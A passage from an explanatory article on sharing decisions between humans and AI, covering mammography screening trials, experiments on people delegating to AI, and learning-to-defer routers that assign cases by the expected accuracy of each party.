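| Effect of the AI's score | "Normal" tag on 57% of examinations, alert on 1.5% | One reader for scores 1–9, two for score 10 |
| Examinations that no radiologist read | None | None |
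| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI / without | 6.7 / 5.7 | 6.4 / 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, with AI / without | 37.4 / 38.3 | 20.9 / 19.4 |
| Reading workload | No comparison with the control group | 44.2% fewer readings |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with AI / without | Not reported | 1.55 / 1.76 |

The two sets of figures measure different things because the designs differ. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, pools MASAI with two other trials of AI-assisted reading and gets a detection ratio of 1.13, but advises against using that ratio because the trials addressed different questions.

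### PRAIM: a normal tag and a safety net

Vara MG, the system used in PRAIM, contains two kinds of model, each of which scores an examination between 0 and 1. One is tuned to miss as few cancers as possible and tags examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. The other is tuned to raise few false alarms and operates the safety net. The radiologist first reads the examination without the safety net's help. If she calls it unsuspicious but the model scores it as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the suspect region marked, and she must either change her decision or reject the suggestion. About two in five examinations get neither a tag nor an alert.

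Two radiologists read every examination, including those tagged normal. If either found an examination suspicious, it went to a consensus conference. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two used the AI viewer, and for 152,970 women only one did. PRAIM therefore tested the AI's scores as advice within double reading, and the AI decided no cases on its own.

In the AI group, the safety net flagged 3,959 examinations. Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 of them, because they had just called those examinations unsuspicious. They accepted 1,077 alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that would otherwise have been missed, but where only one reader used the AI, the other might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 examinations with rejected alerts.

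The normal tags give an idea of what would happen if the AI decided cases without a radiologist. In the AI group, it tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every six recalls among the group's other examinations. The AI also computed tags for the control group, but nobody saw them. Across both groups, the 262,055 examinations tagged normal contained 45 known cancers, or 1.7 per 10,000. This rate is below the illustrative threshold of 7 per 10,000 worked out earlier, but it excludes any cancers that the radiologists also missed.

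Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged examinations. The reading load would have fallen by 56.7%. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. This scenario is full delegation, but the study only calculated its results and did not test it. In the actual study, radiologists read tagged examinations faster, with a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 seconds for examinations without a tag or alert. The study could not time the control group, so it did not measure how much reading time was saved.

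The comparison between the groups is weakened because radiologists could see the normal tag before choosing their software. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to another program for the rest, which put more of the suspicious examinations in the control group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the pair of readers and the tag. Without this adjustment, the figures are much less favourable to AI, with 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI against 6.0 without, and 44.5 recalls against 38.4. The adjustment more than doubles the difference in detection and reverses the difference in recalls. A placebo test, which applied the same method where there was no AI effect to find, gave a difference close to zero, so the adjustment seems to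 work, but the result depends heavily on it.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. The detection rate for ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

### MASAI: one reader or two

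MASAI has no such selection problem, because a computer assigned the women at random. Its AI, Transpara, gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. The reading rules, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) set out in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, were these:

- Scores 1 to 9: one radiologist read the examination.
- Score 10: two radiologists read it, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
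- The riskiest 1%: the readers had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
- No score, for example after a software failure: two radiologists read it, as in the control group.

Under these rules, about 48,900 examinations were each read by one radiologist, and the 3,800 with a score of 10 were each read by two. The AI gave no score to 368 examinations. Any reader could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. The AI decided only whether a second radiologist would read an examination, and never cleared or recalled a woman itself.

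Most of the 44.2% reduction in readings came from that single decision. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, including those at consensus meetings, and 109,692 in the control group. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, an increase of 29%. The number of false alarms was almost the same, 772 with AI and 765 without. Radiologists found more invasive and in situ cancers with AI, but not more of the lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ.

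The extra cancers were probably found because of what the remaining readers saw, since removing the second reader could hardly have helped. The remaining readers knew the risk score before they began, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could switch on marks over suspicious regions after first looking without them. Hernström and colleagues showed the scores deliberately, so that readers would be more alert on high-risk examinations, where cancer is common, and slower to recall on low-risk ones. This makes the low-prevalence effect useful, provided the scores are right. The radiologists did not simply follow the AI, since they recalled only 39% of the women in the riskiest 1%. So the saving in labour came from delegation and the gain in detection probably came from assistance, but the trial had no group that received only one of the two.

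Even if AI raises the detection rate, it could lead single readers to overlook cancers that then surface between screening rounds. The trial's main aim was to compare the rates of these interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The trial had defined success in advance as no more than 20% extra interval cancers, and the AI group met this criterion because the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers is too small for the trial to establish that AI reduced them.

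Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was calculated as the cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which gives 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. The AI group therefore has 65 more known cancers, although two random groups of nearly equal size should contain about the same number. Chance may explain some of the gap. The rest would be cancers that also exist in the control group but that nobody has found yet. Some will appear at the next screening round, and early detection may help women with such cancers. Others might never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial's analyses did not have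 overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as endpoints.

### Leaving examinations unread

A Spanish team has tested the full design, in which radiologists do not read low-risk examinations. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by almost as much. According to Radiology Business's *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, team leader Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues cautioned that a programme would need further quality checks if radiologists stopped reviewing a large share of examinations.

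*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study, shows what such checks would have to catch. The manufacturer says the algorithm was the same as MASAI's, but in this study two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the score. The AI missed 13 of 115 cancers, most of them with a score of 9, just under the cutoff. Four scored 7 or lower, including two that scored 2. Three of the four were triple-negative, an aggressive type. Under MASAI's rule, one radiologist would still have read each of these four mammograms. Under a rule that left scores of 1 to 7 unread, all four would have been confident errors like the 16 in the worked example.

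Unlike Chow, programmes also tend to choose the threshold by fixing the coverage first and accepting the error rate that results. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a simulation that cleared every examination with a score of 3 or less, a cutoff chosen in advance to exclude about half of them. Coverage can drift, however. Transpara's makers had set its scale so that about a tenth of examinations would fall at each score, but only 7.2% of those in MASAI scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British services ran Google's system live, the scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting.

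MASAI used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a programme that recalls few women. In November 2026, England began a trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues (2026) report in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that Italy's national guideline already suggests using AI to choose between one reader and two, with a person still reading every mammogram.

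## The human decides first and hands over cases to the AI

A person can also first read every statement, label the ones she feels sure about and pass the rest to the AI, whose labels are final. Which statements go to the AI depends on her own sense of certainty, instead of the AI's confidence score as in the previous design. This saves less labour because she has to read every statement, but she controls which ones the AI labels.

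In principle, she needs no knowledge of the AI. If she hands over only statements that she would have labelled wrongly, even a bad AI can't make the result worse. In practice, she will also hand over some that she would have got right. Take the checker and the AI from the first example, where she labels 850 of 1,000 statements correctly, the AI labels 900 correctly, and the AI is right on 100 of her 150 mistakes. Suppose she hands over 150 statements:

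| What she hands over | Correct labels in total |
|---|---|
| Exactly her 150 mistakes | 950 |
| 75 mistakes and 75 statements she would have got right | about 896 |
| 150 statements picked at random | about 858 |

Among the cases handed over in the middle row, the AI corrects 50 of the checker's 75 mistakes and replaces about 4 of her 75 correct labels with wrong ones. A random selection of the same number of cases would contain only 22 or 23 of her mistakes, so she picks out her own mistakes far better than chance. The pair still does slightly worse than the AI alone.

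### Three conditions for a gain

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) name three conditions for delegation to outperform the better of the two parties working alone, whether the human or the AI delegates. The human and the AI must have complementary knowledge, so that each can solve some cases the other can't. The delegating party must recognise which cases those are. It must then follow a rule that sends each case to the party better suited to it.

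They expect the first condition to hold wherever people can't fully explain how they make a decision, because an AI that learns from outcomes will arrive at different rules. For the second, they think metaknowledge, the ability to judge one's own ability, matters most. A checker with good metaknowledge can tell whether her label is likely to be right before she sees the answer. Her confidence then has good calibration and discrimination.

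### Study 1: the same images, delegated in both directions

In August 2018, Fügener and colleagues recruited 449 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone received the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, chose one of ten labels for each, and earned 5 cents per correct label. The AI was Inception v3, an image classifier from 2016.

One group of 154 people could also press a button to hand the photograph to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but never saw its answers, and they earned the same amount for a correct label whether they or the AI supplied it.

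| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| Humans hand over to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI hands over to humans | 87.0% |
| Oracle ceiling | 89.9% |

The handover button raised people's accuracy by about two points, which could be due to chance, and left them three points below the AI alone. When the AI handed cases to people instead, it gained 10 of a possible 12.9 points.

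However, the researchers only simulated the AI handing over photographs. A separate group of 146 people labelled all 100, and the researchers then paired each person's labels with the AI's. They used the person's label wherever the AI's score for its best label was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of the humans-alone group. Like the simulations on old mammograms, this assumes that people would label the handed-over cases as they did before. The exact threshold mattered little, since any value between 65% and 81% gave more than 84% accuracy.

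*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 196 people in which an AI chose which images to hand over to a human. Humans and the AI together performed better than either did alone, and people did equally well whether or not they knew that an AI had picked their images. But this AI had learned to estimate when a person would be right, so it could choose images that suited people, which a plain threshold can't do.

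The gap between the two directions also remained when Fügener and colleagues made the task harder in 2021 by lowering the resolution of the photographs. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people scored 48%. People who could delegate to the AI reached 51%, while the simulated handover from AI to humans reached about 63% at its best threshold.

On the fitted trend lines, about 2% of people handed over a photograph that everybody could label, and about 18% handed over one that 70% of people could label. The rate should have kept rising as the photographs got harder, but it stayed at about 18% even for those that only one person in five could label. Of the 100 photographs, 41 were in this difficult range where the rate stayed flat.

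### Study 2: explaining and enforcing the rule

People might not have thought of a good rule for delegating. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as they liked. The researchers advised a second group to hand over every photograph they rated below 4, and the software did this automatically for the third.

| Group | Photographs handed over | Accuracy |
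|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

Enforcement raised accuracy by 2.7 points over free choice, which was only just statistically significant. People now matched the AI's accuracy of 77.0%, so they could have done about as well by handing over everything. They delegated around half of the difficult photographs, but still chose which ones almost at random.

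They had some metaknowledge, but it was weak. If this group would have scored 71.7% alone, as in Study 1, handing over a random third of the photographs would have raised its accuracy to about 73.5%, four points below what it achieved. In the free-choice group, people correctly classified 87% of the photographs they kept and rated 4 for certainty, 68% of those rated 3, 52% of those rated 2 and 43% of those rated 1.

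The rule also has a weakness. In those last figures, people were often right even at the lowest certainty, so the other party's error rate matters here too, as it does in Chow's rule. A person therefore does need to know something about the AI. In experiments, *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with what people find hard. Someone who believes this has little reason to hand over her hardest cases, which may partly explain why delegation stopped rising with difficulty.

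### Poor metaknowledge or reluctance to use AI

The main rival explanation is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues used the term in 2015 for their finding that people who see an algorithm make a mistake lose more confidence in it than they would in a person who made the same mistake.

Fügener and colleagues reject this explanation for their results. People consistently handed over the photographs they felt least sure about, and they delegated more than twice as often once they knew the rule. Enforcing the rule improved results by only 0.8 points over explaining it, so unwillingness to follow it can't have made much difference. In a third experiment, with 289 people in 2021, about half saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of the time, against 12.0% without this feedback. The feedback showed people both the AI's mistakes and their own,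 but it neither discouraged them from delegating nor improved their delegation.

Some of the data fits a reluctance to delegate. When delegation was enforced, people reported higher certainty whatever the difficulty, and the researchers suggest that some did so to stop the software from taking photographs away. The third experiment is harder to explain by poor metaknowledge about individual cases. Its participants, whom the researchers describe as more careless during the pandemic, scored about 54%. They could have scored 77% by handing over every photograph, but half of them handed over one or none. They only needed to know that the AI was better overall, not which photographs were difficult, to see that handing over everything would raise their score.

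In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people chose between accepting a simulated AI's output and acting independently. Their choices depended more on how accurate they thought the AI was than on confidence in themselves. They adjusted this belief about the AI only about half as much as the evidence warranted, and carried part of it over to the next task, where the AI's accuracy was different.

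Each explanation probably accounts for a different part of the result. Reluctance or misplaced confidence could explain why people hand over so few cases when left to themselves, while poor metaknowledge better explains why they gained so little from handing over far more.

### Tests with professionals

The original participants were not specialists, and image classifiers have improved a lot since 2016. Later experiments have used other tasks and more experienced people. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) asked 149 German estate agents to predict the asking prices of four flats each and let them hand any flat to an AI. The agents expected 54% of their predictions to be within 10% of the true price, but 11% were.

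Half of the agents had first seen charts of how the AI weighs features such as living space and year of construction. They were less overconfident than the other agents, delegated 54% of the flats rather than 41%, and kept flats that they predicted more accurately. The average error of agent and AI combined was about €184,000, compared with about €335,000 for agents who had not seen the charts. The AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000, so even the agents who saw the charts would have done better to delegate every flat.

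In the second experiment, which measured discrimination directly, finance and insurance workers judged whether borrowers had repaid their loans. In a pilot, people were right on 80.5% of one set of loans and 46.2% of another. Yet in the main experiment, participants without the charts were almost as confident on the second set as on the first, reporting average confidence of 67.5% and 69.8% respectively.

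The charts widened that difference to five points and raised combined accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. They mainly helped people who noticed that the AI reasoned differently from them. Since the charts did not change people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy, the improvement supports the metaknowledge explanation.

Experts can be better at judging when they are right if their work penalizes overconfidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Any player could interrupt a question to answer it, but a wrong answer lost the team points and its chance at the question. The humans were wrong on 20.0% of their interruptions and the AI agents on 29.4%. AI usually has the advantage in knowing when to answer, but these questions were written to expose weaknesses in AI,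 and the models are now old.

### Training people to delegate better

Feedback about the AI can help in the right combination, whereas the third Fügener experiment found that feedback about oneself is not enough. *Enhancing AI Use* tested two kinds of feedback about the AI: its certainty, shown before each decision, and whether it had been right, shown afterwards. Either one alone had no effect on combined performance or harmed it. Together they improved it, because people could check how reliable the AI's certainty was. According to the paper's appendix, people delegated about 20% of decisions with neither signal and 29% with both, and the benefit of combining the signals became clear only in the second half of 100 images. People with a strong need for control delegated less.

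In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested messages that told people how much they had relied on an AI assistant. Among 704 people practising fractions, the messages roughly halved the odds of asking the assistant for a complete answer. People who received them also did better on a later test without AI. The experiment measured how much people handed over and how much they learned, so it doesn't show whether such messages help people choose the right cases to hand over.

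Working with AI may also weaken the self-assessment this design depends on. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews evidence that language models can improve people's output while making them worse at judging their own performance.

### Language models as delegators

The AI's advantage in Study 1 came from a classifier whose scores closely matched its accuracy. The scores averaged 76.9%, and the classifier labelled 77 of the 100 photographs correctly. A language model that decides in words whether to keep a case may judge its own accuracy less well. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) had models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, and found that some delegation decisions directly contradicted the reasoning that preceded them.

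In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted a single sentence into a model's reasoning before it chose between answering and using a tool. A neutral sentence, one that expressed neither confidence nor doubt, had little effect in most of the 18 experiments, but it cut one model's delegation rate by 31 percentage points on one set of questions.

None of these later experiments compared both directions on the same cases. The 13-point gap in Study 1 is therefore good evidence about a well-calibrated classifier working with untrained people, but weaker evidence about a current language model working with a specialist. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta have since modelled how to divide the work, including when AI should replace a person and when it should work with one.

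### Confident mistakes and unchecked answers

When a person hands over only the cases she is unsure about, the AI cannot correct her confident mistakes. In the fact-checking example where she would have mislabelled half of the 150 statements she handed over, about 104 wrong labels remain. Of these, 75 are on statements she felt sure about and kept. The AI would have labelled 50 of those 75 correctly.

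The AI made the other 29 or so errors, and nobody checks its answers before they become final. Its error rate on the statements it receives is about 20%, twice its rate on the whole stream, because she passes on a disproportionate share of difficult ones. An audit should therefore sample both the statements she kept and those she handed over. A random 100 of those she kept would contain about 9 errors, compared with about 20 in a random 100 of those she handed over.

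## Routed teams, in which a separate rule assigns each case

For each case, a router estimates the AI's and the human's chances of being right and assigns the case to the party with the better chance, whose label is final. Assigning cases by only the AI's confidence or only the person's own certainty ignores how well the other party would do. CoDoC, the mammography system described earlier, is a simple router.

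Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this approach learning to defer. In their example, a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should keep them despite its low confidence. If the doctor knows some other disease very well, the model should hand over cases of that disease even when its confidence is fairly high.

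### The objective and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as the error rate of the whole team. Let x be what the system can observe about a case, y the correct label, h(x) the AI's label and m the human's label. The router's decision r(x) is 0 if the AI keeps the case and 1 if the human gets it. Training should then minimise

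E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where E is the average over all cases and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the human's errors on the cases she receives. The rule that minimises the total is

send the case to the human if P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y = k | x)

The left side is the human's chance of being right on this case. The right side is the probability of the most likely label k, which is the AI's chance of being right if its probabilities are accurate.

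Suppose the AI's confidence in its label for a statement with a Finnish source is 70%, and the checker, who can't read Finnish, would be right 55% of the time. The AI should classify that statement. If the AI's confidence is 85% on a statement about local politics, but the checker would be right 95% of the time, the checker should classify it. A rule that sends the checker only the statements on which the AI's confidence is below 80% would assign both to the wrong party.

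Madras and colleagues show that their objective reduces to the plain threshold when the human's expected loss is the same for every case. In general, the best rule is therefore Chow's rule with a human error rate h that varies from case to case, and the cost c of a human label can be added as before.

### Training a router

A router learns from cases that record what the system can observe, the correct label and the human's label. The simplest method uses two models. One predicts the correct label, the other predicts whether the human will be right, and the case goes to whichever of the AI or the human is more likely to be right, according to these models. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) estimates AI and human errors separately in this way.

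Mozannar and Sontag instead train one network with an output for each label and one extra output for "defer". The largest output decides what happens to the case. If q stands for the outputs, scaled to add up to one, the loss on each training case is

−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(defer)

The first term pushes the network towards the correct label. The second pushes it towards deferring, but only on cases that the human got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each label's output settles at the label's probability and the defer output at P(human right), both divided by 1 + P(human right). If a statement has a 70% chance of being true and the checker has an 80% chance of being right, the outputs are 0.70/1.8 = 0.39 for "true", 0.17 for "false" and 0.44 for "defer". The defer output is the largest, so the statement goes to the checker, as it should under the best rule.

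Training the classifier and the assignment rule together helps most when data is scarce, because the network doesn't have to learn cases that the human handles well. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs from ten classes, with a simulated human who was always right on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the team's accuracy was 70.1% when a single network was trained for both tasks and 62.3% when two models were trained separately. In tests on the full training set, with simulated humans of varying skill, the average advantage was about one percentage point.

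A router can be trained without a human label for every case. In another test, 5,000 images had labels from online annotators, and 50,000 more had only the correct label. The researchers trained a model on the first group to predict when an average annotator would err, and used its predictions in place of the missing human labels in the second. The resulting team was right on 96.3% of new images, compared with 95.2% for the simulated annotator alone, and the AI labelled about half of them. The two-model method assigned 79% of the images to the AI but was right on only 95.1%, slightly below the simulated annotator.

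Madras and colleagues point out that people tend to make similar mistakes, so the human labels can also come from many people. A new checker could then start work without first labelling thousands of cases, but the router would assign her cases as if she were an average checker.

Madras and colleagues also tested whether a router could learn where a decision-maker is unreliable. They used records of criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend. The simulated decision-maker had information that the AI lacked, but they flipped 30% of its answers for younger defendants. The router learned to send the decision-maker fewer cases with younger defendants and more with older ones, and the best teams were more accurate than either the AI or the decision-maker alone.

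### Ranking cases when human time is limited

The best rule sends the human every case on which she is more likely to be right, which may be more than she has time for. The router then has to rank cases by expected gain, the human's chance of being right minus the AI's. Suppose she has time for one of these three:

| Case | AI's chance of being right | Human's chance of being right | Expected gain |
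|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 58% | 3 points |
| B | 70% | 95% | 25 points |
| C | 90% | 92% | 2 points |

A rule that hands over the AI's least confident case picks A, for an expected 0.58 + 0.70 + 0.90 = 2.18 correct labels. The gain rule picks B, which raises the expected total to 2.40. The AI alone would average 2.15, and a human with time for all three cases would average 2.45, so handing over B alone provides most of the possible improvement.

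*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that ranking cases by this difference is optimal when each of two parties must handle a fixed share. With more parties, the best rule gives each one a "shadow price" and assigns each case to the party whose accuracy minus its shadow price is highest. In the example, the human handles only B if the shadow price on her time is between 3 and 25 points. This price plays the same role as the cost c in Chow's rule, but it depends on how scarce her time is, not on her wage.

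In practice, nobody knows the right penalties or accuracies at the start. Wu and colleagues' method learns the accuracies from results and raises the penalty on a party that has recently received more than its share. The shares are targets, so a human with a 10% share gets 10% of the cases even if the AI is better at everything. She gets the cases where her accuracy is closest to the AI's.

A fixed share also does not adjust for how busy reviewers are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the penalty for handing over a case depends on the current state of the review system, so the same statement might go to a person when the system is quiet and stay with the AI when it is busy.

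Automation also frees time that people can spend on the remaining cases. Raghu and colleagues studied this with photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's was 4%. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, partly because several doctors could examine each photograph the algorithm did not label. If the algorithm labels half of the photographs, for example, doctors can read each remaining photograph twice without increasing the total number of readings.

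The algorithm made no errors on a group of about 40% of the photographs. If that group can be identified in advance, automating its classification could make sense even for a hospital that considers a machine's error much worse than a doctor's.

### Differences between cases and within a case

So far, the router has had two choices. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, add a third, in which a person labels the case after seeing the AI's advice. They call this augmentation, and call labelling by the AI alone automation. Which one is better depends on two kinds of complementarity:

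- Between-task complementarity means that people and the AI are good at different cases. It favours automation, because the AI can take the cases it does best and leave people free for the others.
- Within-task complementarity means that a person working on a case can tell good advice from bad. It favours augmentation.

Proofs in their online appendix, *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, show where the limits lie. Let a be the AI's chance of being right on a case and b the human's. Let r be the chance that a person who would have been wrong accepts correct advice, and s the chance that a person who would have been right gives in to incorrect advice. With advice, her accuracy is

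a · [b + r(1 − b)] + (1 − a) · b(1 − s)

This treats the two parties' errors on a given case as independent. Now divide the AI's odds of being right, a/(1 − a), by the human's odds, b/(1 − b). If people accept correct advice more readily than incorrect advice, so that r is greater than s, the best arrangement depends on this ratio:

| AI's odds divided by human's odds | Best arrangement |
|---|---|
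| Below s/r | Human alone |
| Between s/r and (1 − s)/(1 − r) | Human with AI advice |
| Above (1 − s)/(1 − r) | AI alone |

A checker might be right 75% of the time on a certain kind of statement, accept 60% of the correct advice she needs (r) and give in to 40% of the incorrect advice (s). She should work alone if the AI's accuracy on those statements is below 67%, and the AI should work alone if it is above 82%. Between those figures, she should label the statements with the AI's advice. If she could tell good advice from bad more reliably, with r at 80% and s at 20%, the middle range would run from 43% to 92%. If she couldn't tell them apart, there would be no middle range, and the service should use whichever of the two is more accurate.

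### Testing the mix on 100 photographs

Fügener and colleagues tested the model on an image task like the one in the earlier handover experiments. One group of 146 people labelled the 100 photographs alone, and 160 others labelled them with the AI's label as advice. The researchers then used these answers to simulate different ways of dividing the work. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with one unaided person per photograph. The last six rows repeat the analysis for subgroups.

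| Group | AI alone | One person with advice on every photograph | Mix chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +8.9 | +11.7 | +19.5 |
| Low between-task complementarity | +9.4 | +8.4 | +9.1 |
| High between-task complementarity | +8.3 | +15.1 | +24.0 |
| Low within-task complementarity | +9.5 | +9.3 | +17.5 |
| High within-task complementarity | +8.3 | +14.3 | +18.6 |
| AI weaker than the people | −8.2 | +1.9 | +6.8 |
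| AI stronger than the people | +25.9 | +21.5 | +25.6 |

The mix did far better than AI alone in most rows, but slightly worse in two: when people and the AI found the same photographs hard, and when the AI was much more accurate than the people. The 19.5-point gain for everyone came mainly from replacing people with the AI on suitable photographs (16.9 points), with another 3.0 points from reallocating people's time. Joint work contributed nothing overall, but it added 6.1 points in the subgroup with high within-task complementarity.

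When there was enough human time for 100 labels, the model assigned the 64 easiest photographs to the AI alone and the next 16 to one person each, with AI advice. The other 84 human labels went to the 20 hardest photographs, so about four people labelled each one without AI.

In the fitted trend lines, when the AI's score for its label is 0.9, a person with the AI's advice is right about 91% of the time, so her work adds almost nothing. When the score is 0.3, one person is right 53% of the time without advice but only 46% with it, and five people without advice are right 71% of the time. People are therefore most useful on the hardest photographs, when they work in groups and don't see the AI's suggestion.

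The time a person saves can also be valuable outside the task. If freeing her from one case produces an extra 0.1 correct labels elsewhere, using her alone is worthwhile only when she is more than 10 percentage points more accurate than the AI. In the appendix's example of people whose strengths closely follow the AI's, no case meets this threshold, and the AI takes every case except those where people make very good use of its advice.

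*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that picks both the party that labels a case and the extra information that party receives, with a fee for each. A party that is worse without help can then be the better choice with it. For instance, the checker who can't read Finnish might become a better choice than the AI once she has a translation.

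### Why more experts can make a router worse

A service with several checkers can give the network a separate defer output for each one. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that standard training methods perform worse as checkers are added. In theory, an extra checker can't make results worse, since the best router would ignore anyone who doesn't help.

The loss function causes this. With one expert, each label's output settles at its probability divided by 1 + P(human right). With several experts, the divisor is 1 plus the sum of their chances of being right. In the earlier example, the outputs for "true" and "false" were 0.39 and 0.17. With ten experts who are each right 80% of the time, the divisor is 9, and the outputs shrink to 0.08 and 0.03. The network has a much smaller difference to learn from, so it becomes worse at labelling the cases it keeps. This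 is a form of underfitting, where a model fails to learn patterns in its training data.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding experts on photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, with simulated experts who each specialised in a few dog breeds. As the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, the team's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with one standard loss function and from 45.8% to 66.6% with another. On MiceBone, an image set with real annotators, increasing the number of annotators from two to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the first loss function.

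On each training case, their remedy counts only the expert whom the network currently scores highest among those who gave the correct label. With this change, the error rate on ImageNet stayed between 41% and 43%, however many experts there were. On MiceBone, the error rate fell from 15.2% to 13.4% as annotators were added.

Adding experts also makes the training data more expensive. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* that standard methods require every expert's label on every training case and assume that all the experts will be available later. In practice, checkers work shifts, go on holiday and leave their jobs, so they are not always available.

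### Experts whose skill drifts

A checker's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A router that has learned only a radiologist's average accuracy will send them too many cases when they are tired and too few when they are fresh.

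Mou and colleagues model the human's accuracy as varying with time as well as with the case. One version of their router learns a separate output for deferring to the human at each position in a work session, and another also uses whether the person's recent labels were right. They tested both on images, with simulated experts whose accuracy varied over time like that of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy declined most sharply, an ordinary router reached 90.4% accuracy and the two new ones reached 93.8% and 93.7%. For the other two annotators, the improvements were about two percentage points and one point.

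The researchers also replayed the annotators' real answers. The gains were similar, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gains could have been due to chance. In a test on chest X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the radiologists' drift to make the methods easier to tell apart, so those results are weak evidence of how much a hospital would gain.

Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback about recent labels reduced performance by at most 0.4 points when people followed that pattern, but feedback mattered more when they didn't. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses a simpler signal, the number of cases the person has already handled, and keeps the AI's share of the work close to a target.

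However, the router gets a person's labels only on the cases it sends her. If it stops sending her cases because she appears tired, it can't detect when she recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending her a case to check. Dang and colleagues build this into their method, which sometimes chooses a party at random. Either way, the service has to find out whether the label was right, which may take days. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using the records only to assign cases.

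### When the router skews the human's cases

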